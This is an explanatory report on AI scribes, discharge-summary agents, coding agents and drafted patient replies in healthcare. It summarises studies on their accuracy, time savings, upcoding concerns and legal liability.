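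AI drafts scored lower than clinicians' own notes in one study and higher in another. NEJM Clinician describes a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration in which human clinicians and 11 AI scribes wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Some recordings had accented speech, background noise or speakers wearing masks. Raters who did not know who had written each note consistently scored the AI notes lower, RT Magazine reports. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments, and the AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, but slightly less accurate.

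One likely reason for the difference is that clinicians in the simulation were writing specifically for the study, while those in the clinic had other patients to see. The AI scribe may therefore write a better note than a hurried physician but a worse one than a physician who has time. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, commenting on another unfavourable comparison, told TechTarget that the time physicians save on writing now goes into reviewing.

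The trials provide little evidence about how scribes affect patient safety. UCLA physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event in about 15,000 visits where scribes were used. By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that never occurs in n cases could still have a true rate as high as 3/n. So even with perfect reporting, 15,000 visits without a serious event would be compatible with a rate of one in 5,000. Reporting was probably far from perfect, because an error in a note may do harm months later in another clinic.

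Evidence on patients' experience is also thin. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patient satisfaction at one medical group. In Wisconsin, 20 patients described more attentive clinicians and clearer explanations, but the researchers had invited 856, and those who took part may have liked the scribe more than those who did not. None of these studies shows that scribes reduce missed diagnoses, medication errors or hospital admissions.

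The vendor may update the scribe without notice, so Afshar and Baumann check its usage data over rolling two-week periods and investigate any sudden shifts.

### Condensing a hospital stay

A scribe works from one conversation, which the reviewing physician has just had. A discharge summary has to condense days or weeks of records, and one complicated stay can produce hundreds of notes, according to *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024). The clinicians who wrote those notes may disagree or change their minds. For the heart-failure patient, the admitting doctor may suspect pneumonia, a cardiologist may rule it out the next day, and a weekend doctor may stop a blood pressure drug "for now". The summary has to give the final diagnosis and tell the family doctor whether to restart the drug. If the weekend doctor never wrote down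 whether to restart it, the agent can't find the answer in the record.

Physicians also often write poor discharge summaries. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research showing that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete, late, or missing a usable plan for after discharge. April Liang, a Stanford hospital physician, estimates that one summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes.

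*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a methods paper by Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), describes MedAgentBrief, an agent that Stanford researchers built to draft discharge summaries. A language model first writes a draft from the admission note and the last progress note, the daily record of how the patient is doing. It then reads the remaining progress notes in order, adds what seems important, and tags each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it looks for claims that the notes do not support and turns the tags into links. Starting with the first and last notes shows the model how the hospital stay began and ended before it reads the details. But if the last note is wrong about the diagnosis, the model may interpret the earlier notes to fit it.

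### The MedAgentBrief pilot

From 1 August to 11 October 2025, the researchers tried the agent on a 24-bed unit where 11 hospitalists (physicians who specialise in hospital care) treated all the patients. Every night, the agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model to write new drafts of discharge summaries, which the physicians received by secure email in the morning. They could ignore the drafts, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). The agent produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 of the final summaries (57%). JAMA Network Open published the results in May 2026.

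Physicians gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts. The table compares their ratings with those from UC Davis.

| | Visit notes, UC Davis (356 rated) | Discharge drafts, Stanford (100 rated) |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 18% | 25% |
| Hallucinations | 11.5% | 2% |
| Other inaccuracies | 9.3% (accidental inclusions) | 20% |
| Highest harm ratings | 5.3% had an error with a risk of serious harm | 1% likely to cause moderate harm, none severe |

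Omissions are the most common error in both columns. Stanford's lower hallucination rate may be due to a newer model, the final check for unsupported claims, or written sources that are easier to work from than speech. The two hospitals also defined and rated errors differently, so the table can't show which tool is safer.

The Stanford physicians judged that 88 drafts had no potential for harm, 11 could cause mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford University's article gives 21 for mild harm, but the total would then exceed 100.) The draft rated moderate noted that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor reading it could have thought the original infection still needed treatment. Independent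 reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk, so even trained readers can disagree about how much an omission matters.

Physicians thought they saved more than 10 minutes per summary, but the record's logs showed much smaller savings. Of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five became faster and two slower. The largest reduction was 2.9 minutes, from a median of 10.7 to 7.8, and even that could be due to chance. The researchers think the physicians overestimated the saving because correcting a draft felt easier than writing one. The logs may also have missed some time, such as reading the chart before opening the summary, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Staff could similarly overestimate the saving in any study that relies on their memory of time saved, including the one at Capio.

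Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, while a separate measure of mental workload did not change significantly. The burnout result comes from ten physicians who answered a survey before and after. There was no comparison group, so their improvement could come from the agent, from fewer or easier patients, or from the research team's attention. According to epocrates, the researchers warned that the benefit could disappear if hospitals use the gains to justify giving physicians more patients.

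A pilot of this size can show that an agent fits into the working day, that physicians choose to use it, and which errors are common, but it is too small to rule out rare, serious errors. By the rule of thumb above, no severe harm in 100 ratings is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or 150 summaries a year in a hospital with 5,000 annual discharges. The ratings may also be too favourable, because physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't, which were probably worse. In other experiments, clinicians noticed only about half of the omissions in a summary, so the true share of drafts with omissions could be well above 25%.

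Comparisons made outside everyday care have had broadly similar results. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), the AI's summaries were more concise than the physicians' but less comprehensive, and they contained more errors, though with low potential for harm. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool built into the electronic health record at NYU Langone in New York. The tool's drafts needed less editing than the physicians' and were at least as complete, but they contained more invented statements. Some of the researchers worked for Epic, the company that sells the record system.

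Hospitals increasingly get such tools from their medical records vendor and have little control over them. Stanford kept MedAgentBrief running for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 before the hospital's vendor introduced a similar product. A good result for MedAgentBrief is weak evidence of how well its replacement works. A Dutch hospital that tested Epic's tool on 292 cases could not choose or replace the language model, as *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* notes. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, add that the field has no standard way to evaluate these summaries, which makes it hard for hospitals to compare products.

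### What the software can record and what the physician must add

An agent can record what people said and did, and what the results were. But a good note also contains things that nobody said and that may not appear anywhere in the record.

| Part of the note | What the agent can record | What the physician must add |
|---|---|---|
| History | The patient's account, and who gave it | Which account to believe if the patient and a relative disagree |
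| Examination | Findings that the physician spoke or entered | Findings that the physician saw or felt and did not mention |
| Assessment | The diagnosis that the physician named | How likely it is, and what else could explain the symptoms |
| Plan | The orders placed and the advice given | Why this treatment, and what would be a reason to change it |
| Discharge instructions | Drugs started and stopped, and tests still pending | What the next doctor should watch most closely |

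In the heart-failure example, an agent can record that the doctor doubled the diuretic on Tuesday and that kidney function had worsened by Wednesday. It can't determine that the doctor expected this and accepted it because the patient was struggling to breathe. If the summary leaves out the reason, the family doctor may see the kidney result and cut the dose, and the fluid will build up again.

If the physician never gave a reason for a change, the agent could easily write a plausible one. That reason would be a guess, but it would become part of the physician's account of the decision once she signed it. Leaving a blank after "reason for the change" would be safer, because she would notice that something was missing. An agent can also remove uncertainty that the physician expressed. One UC Davis draft included an instruction to take a drug for a month, although the physician had made continuing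 it depend on a condition. The draft was wrong, though it was shorter and clearer than what the physician had said.

Wisconsin's quality scores fit this division. In 7,966 sampled notes, accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5 and thoroughness 4.57, but combining information into a coherent picture scored lowest, at 3.97. If physicians explain their reasoning aloud during the visit, the scribe can record their actual reasoning, and the patient hears it too. This works less well when a physician is considering a frightening diagnosis that she doesn't yet want to mention.

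An agent's draft sometimes includes information the physician has missed. Liang found MedAgentBrief most useful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not the reason for the stay but mattered to the primary care team. She said the drafts included things she hadn't been fully aware of. But a doctor who has just met a patient is also poorly placed to catch errors in the draft, so physician approval may protect patients least in the cases where the agent is most helpful.

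### How an error spreads through the record

An error in a draft note becomes part of the evidence that everyone else uses once the physician signs it. If the UC Davis physician had signed the note with the false diabetes diagnosis, the next doctor could have copied the diagnosis into a referral, and an agent could have put it in a discharge summary. A later reader might then have taken the three documents as independent confirmation of diabetes, although the error in all three came from one sentence in the original note.

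If each new reader catches the error at the detection rate d, the chance that it survives k readers is

(1 − d)^k

If each reader has a one-in-three chance of catching the error, it has about a 30% chance of getting past three readers. The real chance may be higher, because that figure is based on every reader having the same chance of catching it, and people have less reason to question a statement that several colleagues have already signed. Any clinician who acts on the diagnosis can also harm the patient before someone notices the error.

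Automatic checks do not solve this problem. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes an agent that finds weakly supported passages in a summary and corrects them before the clinician signs. This can remove a diagnosis that the model invented, but not a false one copied from an earlier note, because the summary matches its source. A source link may make the error more convincing, since it leads the reviewer to a note that a colleague signed.

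Correcting a summary doesn't remove an error from the note it was based on. MedAgentBrief wrote a new draft from the notes each night, so a physician who deleted a false statement from Monday's draft could have found it again in Tuesday's. To stop the error from coming back, someone has to correct the original note and then look for copies in referrals and letters already sent.

New errors can also enter when software summarises a correct record. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of earlier notes. Missing and confusing information was more common than invented information. One summary, however, changed a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, to "severe". A physician who trusted the summary could have started planning treatment the patient did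 not need. If she had also copied "severe" into her own signed note, the error would have become part of the record used for the next summary.

Later readers are less likely to notice an omission than a false statement, because they have no statement to question. If a scribe leaves out the patient's weight loss, the recording may be the only proof that the patient mentioned it, and a hospital that deletes recordings soon after the visit loses that proof.

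Software could flag some false statements in a summary because they conflict with other parts of the record. For example, if a summary lists diabetes but the patient has normal blood glucose and takes no diabetes drugs, the diagnosis is probably wrong. Omitted uncertainty is harder to detect this way. If a summary changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the X-ray and antibiotics are consistent with both, and a later doctor would have to read the original note to learn that the diagnosis was only suspected.

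## Clinical coding and billing

A signed note is also the basis of a bill. In the United States, a clinician or professional coder chooses the codes, and the practice or hospital sends them in a claim to the insurer, which pays based on them. Health agencies use the same codes to count diseases. A false diabetes diagnosis in a visit note can end up in the insurer's files and public statistics, as well as in the next doctor's referral.

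### Diagnosis codes and service codes

Diagnosis codes describe what is wrong with the patient. American hospitals and practices use ICD-10-CM, the US version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, which has more than 70,000 codes arranged as a tree. In A22.7, for example, A22 means anthrax and the final 7 narrows it to sepsis caused by anthrax. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) explains why choosing a code is hard. A coder must find the most specific code that applies, but the word "sepsis" appears 39 times across several chapters. An alphabetical index shows which context each code belongs to, and 115 pages of guidelines govern how codes combine and in what order they appear. A professional coder needs about 30 minutes to code an average hospital stay.

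Service codes describe what the clinician did. US physicians take them from CPT, the AMA's code set. An office visit with an established patient has five levels, 99211 to 99215, and a higher level pays more. Since 2021, physicians have chosen the level either by the total time they spent on the visit that day or by the complexity of their decisions. A visit qualifies for a level by complexity if it meets that level on two of three measures: the problems the physician dealt with, the information they reviewed and the risk of the treatment.

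Diagnosis codes affect payment too, in ways that depend on the type of insurance:

| What the insurer or government pays for | What determines the amount | Detail that can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| An office visit | The level of the service code | More problems or riskier treatment |
| A hospital stay | The group of diagnoses the stay falls into | A complication or second illness |
| A year's cover in Medicare Advantage (private plans for people on Medicare, mostly over 65) | How ill the member's diagnoses make her appear | Any listed chronic disease |

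### One visit, two defensible bills

Suppose a woman sees her regular physician about her blood pressure. It is at target, and he renews her tablets. As she gets up to leave, she asks about her diabetes, which she controls by diet and which a specialist clinic follows. The physician opens last month's blood result, tells her it looks fine and advises her to carry on. The visit is too short to justify a high billing level based on time, so he chooses the level based on complexity.

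| | Diabetes not counted | Diabetes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | One stable chronic illness (low) | Two stable chronic illnesses (moderate) |
| Treatment risk | Prescription drug (moderate) | Prescription drug (moderate) |
| Diagnosis codes | I10 (high blood pressure) | I10 and E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications) |
| Service code | 99213 | 99214 |

One coder could reasonably include the diabetes because the physician checked a result and gave advice, while another could leave it out because a different clinic manages the disease and the physician's quick look didn't change anything. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives $10 to $40 as an example of the payment difference between codes. At that rate, a practice with 1,000 borderline visits a year would gain $10,000 to $40,000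 by always choosing the higher-paying code. If the patient were in a Medicare Advantage plan, the diabetes code could also raise what the government pays the plan.

A physician who writes the note from memory that evening may well forget to include the diabetes discussed during the visit. If an ambient scribe records the conversation, a coding agent can find the diabetes in the note. The bill for the same visit would then be higher, even though the agent invented nothing.

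### How a coding agent works

Motzfeldt and colleagues modelled their agent on the four steps that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) teaches its coders. The agent first extracts passages that might justify a code, such as "blood pressure at target" and the remark about the blood result. It then looks up matching terms in the alphabetical index to get a list of candidate codes. Next, it checks the candidates against the code tree and the guidelines for the relevant chapter. Finally, it removes codes that exclude each other and puts the rest in order. Each code can then go to the reviewer with its supporting passage attached.

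Other designs add stricter checks. In *KREL* (2026), a language model compares each candidate code with the passages and the coding rules, and rates it as supported, possible or not supported. The system keeps both the supported and the possible codes. That may suit a research test, but a hospital would do better to send the possible codes to a person, since a claim needs support in the record. *MedDCR* (2025) describes software that automatically searches for better sequences of steps, for instance by adding a step that removes near-duplicate codes.

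*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Eng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses its own order of steps. It has nine tools for searching the official reference books, and the software rejects any code the agent has not found through a search. The agent therefore can't submit a code that doesn't exist, but it can still submit a real one that doesn't fit the patient.

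In August 2026 the record vendor Oracle Health added coding to its Clinical AI Agent for outpatient visits in the United States. According to *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review* (Pennic, 2026), the agent analyses the conversation between clinician and patient and suggests professional fee codes, which cover the clinician's own work. The suggestions appear where clinicians place orders in the record. The clinician reviews, edits and confirms them before submission, so the feature belongs to the third grade of authority, in which the action waits for approval. TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features* reports that the company wants to reduce inaccuracies and manual work, but gives no figures for how often the suggestions are right.

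An agent that codes from the conversation can produce a claim that the final note doesn't support. For example, the agent may count diabetes toward the claim because it came up in the visit. If the physician then deletes the mention of it from the draft note, an insurer auditing the claim won't find support for it there. The software would have to check the codes again after the physician's last edit.

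### How accurate coding agents are

"Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders" (Soroush et al., *NEJM AI*, 2024) tested general models that had to produce codes from memory. Newer agents look codes up, which helps most with rare ones. When Eng and colleagues removed Claude Opus 4.6's tools, its score on rare codes fell from 0.354 to 0.182.

These scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (P, the share of suggested codes that are correct) and recall (R, the share of correct codes that the system suggests):

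F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a hospital stay has ten correct codes and the agent suggests twelve, six of which are right. Precision is then 50%, recall is 60%, and F1 is 0.55 out of a possible 1.

Motzfeldt and colleagues tested their agent on MDACE, a set of hospital records in which human coders marked the text that supports each code. The agent's best version scored 0.43, compared with 0.48 for PLM-ICD, a 2022 classifier trained on coded notes from the same hospital. When rare and common codes counted equally, the agent scored higher, at 0.28 to 0.25. These tests limited the choice to about 1,000 codes. When a smaller version of the agent chose from all 70,000, its score dropped from 0.38 to 0.32.

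Eng and colleagues compared three kinds of system in September 2026, using discharge summaries from a single institution. They tested the systems on 150 summaries chosen to include rare codes and another 153 that involved injuries. An injury often needs several matching codes. If a man breaks his wrist falling off a ladder in his garden, the coder records the fracture, the fall and the place, and adds a character to show whether this is the first treatment.

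| F1 score | Rare codes | Common codes | Rare injury codes | Common injury codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD (trained classifier) | 0.227 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.435 |
| Fixed steps, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Free choice of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.280 |

The fixed-step system is Motzfeldt and colleagues' design running on a newer model. It did best on rare codes but almost completely failed on injuries, because its set sequence did not bring up the matching codes for cause and place. The agent with free choice did better on injuries but still missed some codes, most of which had never appeared in its searches. A hospital that tested only common diagnoses would not discover this weakness until the emergency department started using the product.

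Across the models with free choice, between 36% and 56% of submitted codes matched the reference list. The agent had looked up and checked most of the wrong codes before submitting them, so more checking by the same agent may do little to help a reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 searched the index less and did worse on rare codes when it was given the classifier's suggestions. Newer models may score higher, but none of these results would justify sending claims without review.

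Vendors report much better figures. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites one developer's claim of more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital health system. The developer also said the emergency departments there cut annual coding costs by over $1 million. These figures are hard to compare with the results above because a product may handle a narrower set of visits and the developer decides what counts as accurate. GAO found few independent studies.

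### Why exact match can mislead

Some studies report exact match, the share of cases in which the system's whole list of codes is identical to the reference list. On MDACE it was only 2% for both the agent and the trained classifier, but the measure is very strict for long lists. A coder who agreed with the reference on each code 95% of the time, independently of the other codes, would reproduce a list of 15 codes only 46% of the time (0.95<sup>15</sup>).

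The reference list may also be wrong or only one of several reasonable answers. The records that Eng and colleagues used include codes for conditions that the note never mentions, so a system loses marks for omitting codes it had no basis to assign. In the blood pressure visit, 99214 would count as an error if the reference list had 99213, even though an experienced coder might have chosen 99214. But disagreement between people explains little of the 2%, because the coders who prepared MDACE agreed almost perfectly once they had settled their differences.

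A fairer test would have independent coders review disputed codes without knowing which ones came from the agent, and would report how the errors change payment. Exact match and F1 treat a missed code for former smoking and a false code for a costly complication as equally bad. Neither measure shows whether the errors raise or lower payments overall. An agent that bills 5% of visits wrongly hardly changes a hospital's income if half the errors are too high and half too low, but insurers and patients overpay if all of them are too high.

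### Coding intensity after scribes arrive

Coding intensity is how complex or sick the codes make patients appear for a given amount of care. It can rise because clinicians now bill for work they used to leave out (correcting underbilling) or because they bill for more than the record or the care supports (upcoding). Both look the same in claims data, so the studies are hard to interpret.

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) made the most careful of the comparisons in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. They followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) across 1.2 million outpatient visits, and compared the 698 who adopted a scribe with the rest, before and after adoption. They measured productivity in relative value units (RVUs), the points US insurers use to price services. Adopters gained 1.81 RVUs a week,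 worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. UCSF reports this as a 5.8% rise, alongside a 2.8% rise in visits. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from seeing more patients, and the rest from billing more per visit.

Insurers did not deny claims more often for physicians who adopted the scribe. That is weak evidence that the codes were right, since an insurer can pay a claim without reading the note. Holmgren and colleagues say they cannot tell accurate coding from upcoding. Physicians also chose whether to use the scribe, so those who adopted it may have differed from those who did not.

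*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a working paper on 1,868 physicians in a large academic network, reports a larger effect. Access to a scribe raised work RVUs by about 35 a month, or 21%. Physicians saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at level 4 or 5. Those changes don't seem to account for the whole gain. A 99213 visit is worth 1.30 work RVUs and a 99215 visit 2.80, so even six extra 99215 visits, plus three others moved up from 99213 to 99215, would add only about 21 work RVUs. The rest may come from procedures or other services.

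Aslim and colleagues conclude that the shift to complex visits reflects care physicians actually delivered, which a scribe records more completely. That is plausible, but they infer it from how the tool works and have not yet compared the bills with the patients' charts.

Trilliant Health, an analytics company, looked at six health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. The analysis had no comparison group, billing rules changed in 2021, and much of the period came before scribes were common. Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would take a conspiracy between vendors or unrelated health systems, but the same pattern could arise without a conspiracy if every system has the same financial reason to prefer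 the higher code.

The strongest sign of overcoding comes from insurers. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield plans and focuses on anaemia from blood loss in women who had just given birth, a diagnosis that can raise the payment for the stay. In hospitals where use of the code had grown most, the share of maternity admissions with it rose from 4.0% in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while blood transfusions went from 0.8% to 1.2%.

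Part of that rise could be a correction, since the other hospitals used the code in about 8% of admissions throughout and the fast-growing group may have been missing cases at first. Many women with anaemia also need only iron, not a transfusion. But correcting for missed cases does not explain a rate one and a half times that of the other hospitals. In an extreme case, one hospital system's rate rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. An insurer checked its charts, and fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria.

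The audit shows that many of the codes were wrong, but not that an AI tool suggested them. Wennberg and colleagues had no data on which hospitals used AI, so they relied on the timing, and they acknowledge that intensity was already rising when people did the coding by hand. The same caution applies to the $2.3 billion in extra spending over three years that HFMA (2026) reports from the insurers' research. A provider-side expert told HFMA that the increase came from better documentation.

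The two sides may disagree less in private. In January 2026, PHTI brought together health systems, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all privately accepted that scribes increase coding intensity. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) treats the increase as established. It is still unclear how much of the increase corrects past underbilling, and finding out would require comparing recordings, notes and claims for the same visits.

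### How insurers respond

Insurers have started to pay less for the higher codes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that in October 2025 Cigna began lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Aetna Better Health has introduced similar reviews.

Automatic cuts cost the insurer little but are inaccurate. If 80 of 100 level 4 claims are justified and the insurer lowers all 100, it stops 20 overpayments and creates 80 underpayments, which the practice has to appeal one at a time. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes this complaint. It attributes higher codes to older, sicker patients and to simpler cases moving out of hospitals, and says that insurers reduce payments without reviewing the records. It also accuses insurers of upcoding for their own benefit, citing, among other examples,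 Aetna, which settled Justice Department allegations of false claims for $117.7 million in March 2026.

Dai and colleagues expect an arms race in which the early gains disappear. As more practices record more detail, insurers would lower their rates and the government would adjust its Medicare Advantage formula. A small clinic that never bought a scribe would then receive the lower rate without having received the temporary increase. They think the effect could be weaker in the English NHS, where coded activity influences some payments but less money may be at stake.

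### Clinician or coder as approver

Oracle's design gives the approval to the clinician, who knows whether she assessed a condition such as diabetes, while a coder has only the note. But few clinicians know the 115 pages of coding guidelines, and many have a financial interest in which code is chosen. Aslim and colleagues note that physicians' pay typically includes a bonus based largely on work units. If 99214 is already filled in and the visit warrants a lower code, the clinician has to change it herself and may earn less as a result.

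Professional coders know the coding rules and can spot a missing cause-of-injury code. GAO reports that coders already widely review AI suggestions, while newer tools may assign codes without a reviewer. Motzfeldt and colleagues argue that current systems should assist coders and are not ready to replace them.

It makes sense to divide the review by what each person can check. The clinician confirms that the diagnoses are real and that she addressed them in this visit, and the coder confirms that the codes follow from the note. Both checks are worth the time for a long hospital stay with many interdependent codes. For a routine office visit, a coder could review a sample, weighted towards cases where the agent proposed a higher level than the clinician usually bills. Dai and colleagues also propose switching off automatic acceptance and comparing random recordings with the signed notes.

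### Who answers for a false claim

For Medicare and other federal programmes, the main law is the False Claims Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim or causes someone else to submit one, and liability can reach three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. An honest mistake is not enough for liability, but "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a physician who approves codes without reading them can't count on ignorance as a defence. Contracts and state fraud laws apply to claims sent to private insurers.

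A physician might read the agent's suggestion, judge in good faith that she assessed the diabetes, and bill 99214. If an auditor disagrees, the practice will probably have to repay the difference, but nobody has committed fraud. But if the hospital's own audit finds that a third of the agent's level 4 suggestions lack support and the hospital leaves the agent running, each further claim looks more like reckless disregard, because the hospital knows about the problem. A vendor that tuned the agent to favour higher codes might also have caused the false claims. No court appears to have decided how the law applies to codes proposed by an AI agent.

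AHA accepts that providers have a legal duty to code properly, whatever tool they use. They need evidence of what happened in the visit to show they did so. Trilliant Health argues that AI scribes make this evidence easy to provide because they leave a digital record of every encounter. But GAO notes that some tools may not store recordings and transcripts, and the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps them for only 30 days. An insurer's audit may come much later, when the only remaining evidence is a note the software drafted.

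## Patient messages, follow-up calls and test results

After a visit, patients send questions, staff call to ask how they are recovering, and someone has to act on test results. Hospitals are delegating parts of this work to agents, but requiring a clinician's approval works better for some parts than others. A clinician can read a drafted reply before it is sent, but on a phone call the patient hears each sentence as soon as the agent speaks it. If an agent overlooks an abnormal result, it produces no draft for a clinician to approve.

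### How drafted replies work

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, uses AI to draft replies. A small language model sorts each incoming message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. A larger model, GPT-4, then writes a draft using the message, the instructions for its category and some facts from the chart, such as allergies, current drugs and future appointments. The physician sees the draft beside the message and chooses to start from it or from a blank page. The physician can't send the draft without reviewing it first.

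The first American studies, from 2024, found no time savings from AI-drafted replies. In a Stanford pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used 20% of the drafts and took as long to reply as before, though they reported less exhaustion. In San Diego, according to *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, physicians spent more time reading and wrote longer replies. In a Boston study that used 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

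The Groningen study shows why the time saving is hard to find. It followed 100 physicians who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. The table gives median times, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.

| How the physician replied | Before starting to write | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping at least a tenth of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
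| From the draft, keeping less than a tenth | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Physicians who kept the draft wrote faster, but reading it first took up the time they saved. Their replies were also longer (54 words compared with 34), but nobody measured whether the added length benefited patients.

Use rates depend heavily on what counts as use. The Groningen physicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, compared with Stanford's 20% use rate, but they kept a tenth or more of the draft in only about a quarter of all replies. The share of replies that started from the draft also varied by specialty, from 100% in orthopaedics to 21% in oncology, although every specialty had the same instructions for the model.

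Automatically drafted replies can also give staff more to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the record logs of 75 staff at a New York health system over ten months. They received more than 55,000 messages in that time, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Many of those presumably needed no answer, such as a patient's thanks, but a draft still appeared. Staff used 19.4% of drafts overall. Replies went out 6.76% sooner with a draft, though staff may have chosen drafts for the easier messages. The software could be improved by predicting which messages need a reply before drafting one.

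### What the drafts get wrong

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing a draft would need to match the clinician's own reply. Their software splits the clinician's reply into sentences and looks for each one in the draft. It counts sentences with no match as text the clinician would have to add, and leftover text in the draft as text the clinician would have to delete. It then combines the two into an F1 score, the measure used earlier for coding agents.

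The best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about the themes a good reply covers, scored 0.26. It drafted 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but the clinician wanted only 20% of the drafts' text. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as 26% less editing than starting from nothing. The study measured edits, not minutes, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) presents the research as a finding about time.

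A score of 0.26 is low, but one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when the researchers used it as the draft for another. Clinicians disagree so much about what to write that even an experienced colleague's draft would need heavy editing. A better general model may therefore not help much, and Seegmiller and colleagues want drafts adapted to each clinician. They also suggest that software could prompt the clinician with a topic, such as asking where the pain is, and leave the wording to her.

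The more dangerous weakness is that models give answers when they should ask about symptoms. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies. Small models that a hospital can run on its own computers did so in 2% when they had no special training or instructions. The same models gave a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. If a patient writes that she has felt dizzy since starting a new tablet, a nurse would probably ask whether she has fainted, while a model is more likely to explain that dizziness is a common side effect. That explanation may be true, so a reviewer who checks only for false statements could overlook the missing question. Special training raised the share of replies with symptom questions to 29%, so developers can correct much of this.

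*Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* found the same problem in primary care. AI replies to 37% of 139 general messages had a weakness in gathering information. The model had access to the patient's medications but not the clinic notes, so it often had to write without information the physician already had.

Software could check for such gaps before the clinician sees the draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* sorts errors into 59 types and gives the AI checker similar past messages with the replies clinicians sent. These examples helped the checker detect incomplete answers and replies that did not fit the clinic's workflow.

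### Whether drafts change the advice

Clinicians miss many errors planted in drafts, and a draft can influence even a clinician who has read it carefully. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, each in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by telling the model what to change. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method produced them.

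The surgeons left 76% of the editable drafts unchanged. One said he edited only where he strongly disagreed. He would have told patients they could wash their hair after two weeks, but he left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another surgeon worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

Nearly all the time saved came from the unedited drafts. Surgeons took 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and an average of 28 seconds with an editable draft. When they edited the draft, they took 50 seconds, almost as long as writing from scratch. The unedited drafts must therefore have taken about 21 seconds each, roughly enough time to read 60 words once. A hospital that wants drafts to save time is in effect relying on its clinicians to leave most of them unedited.

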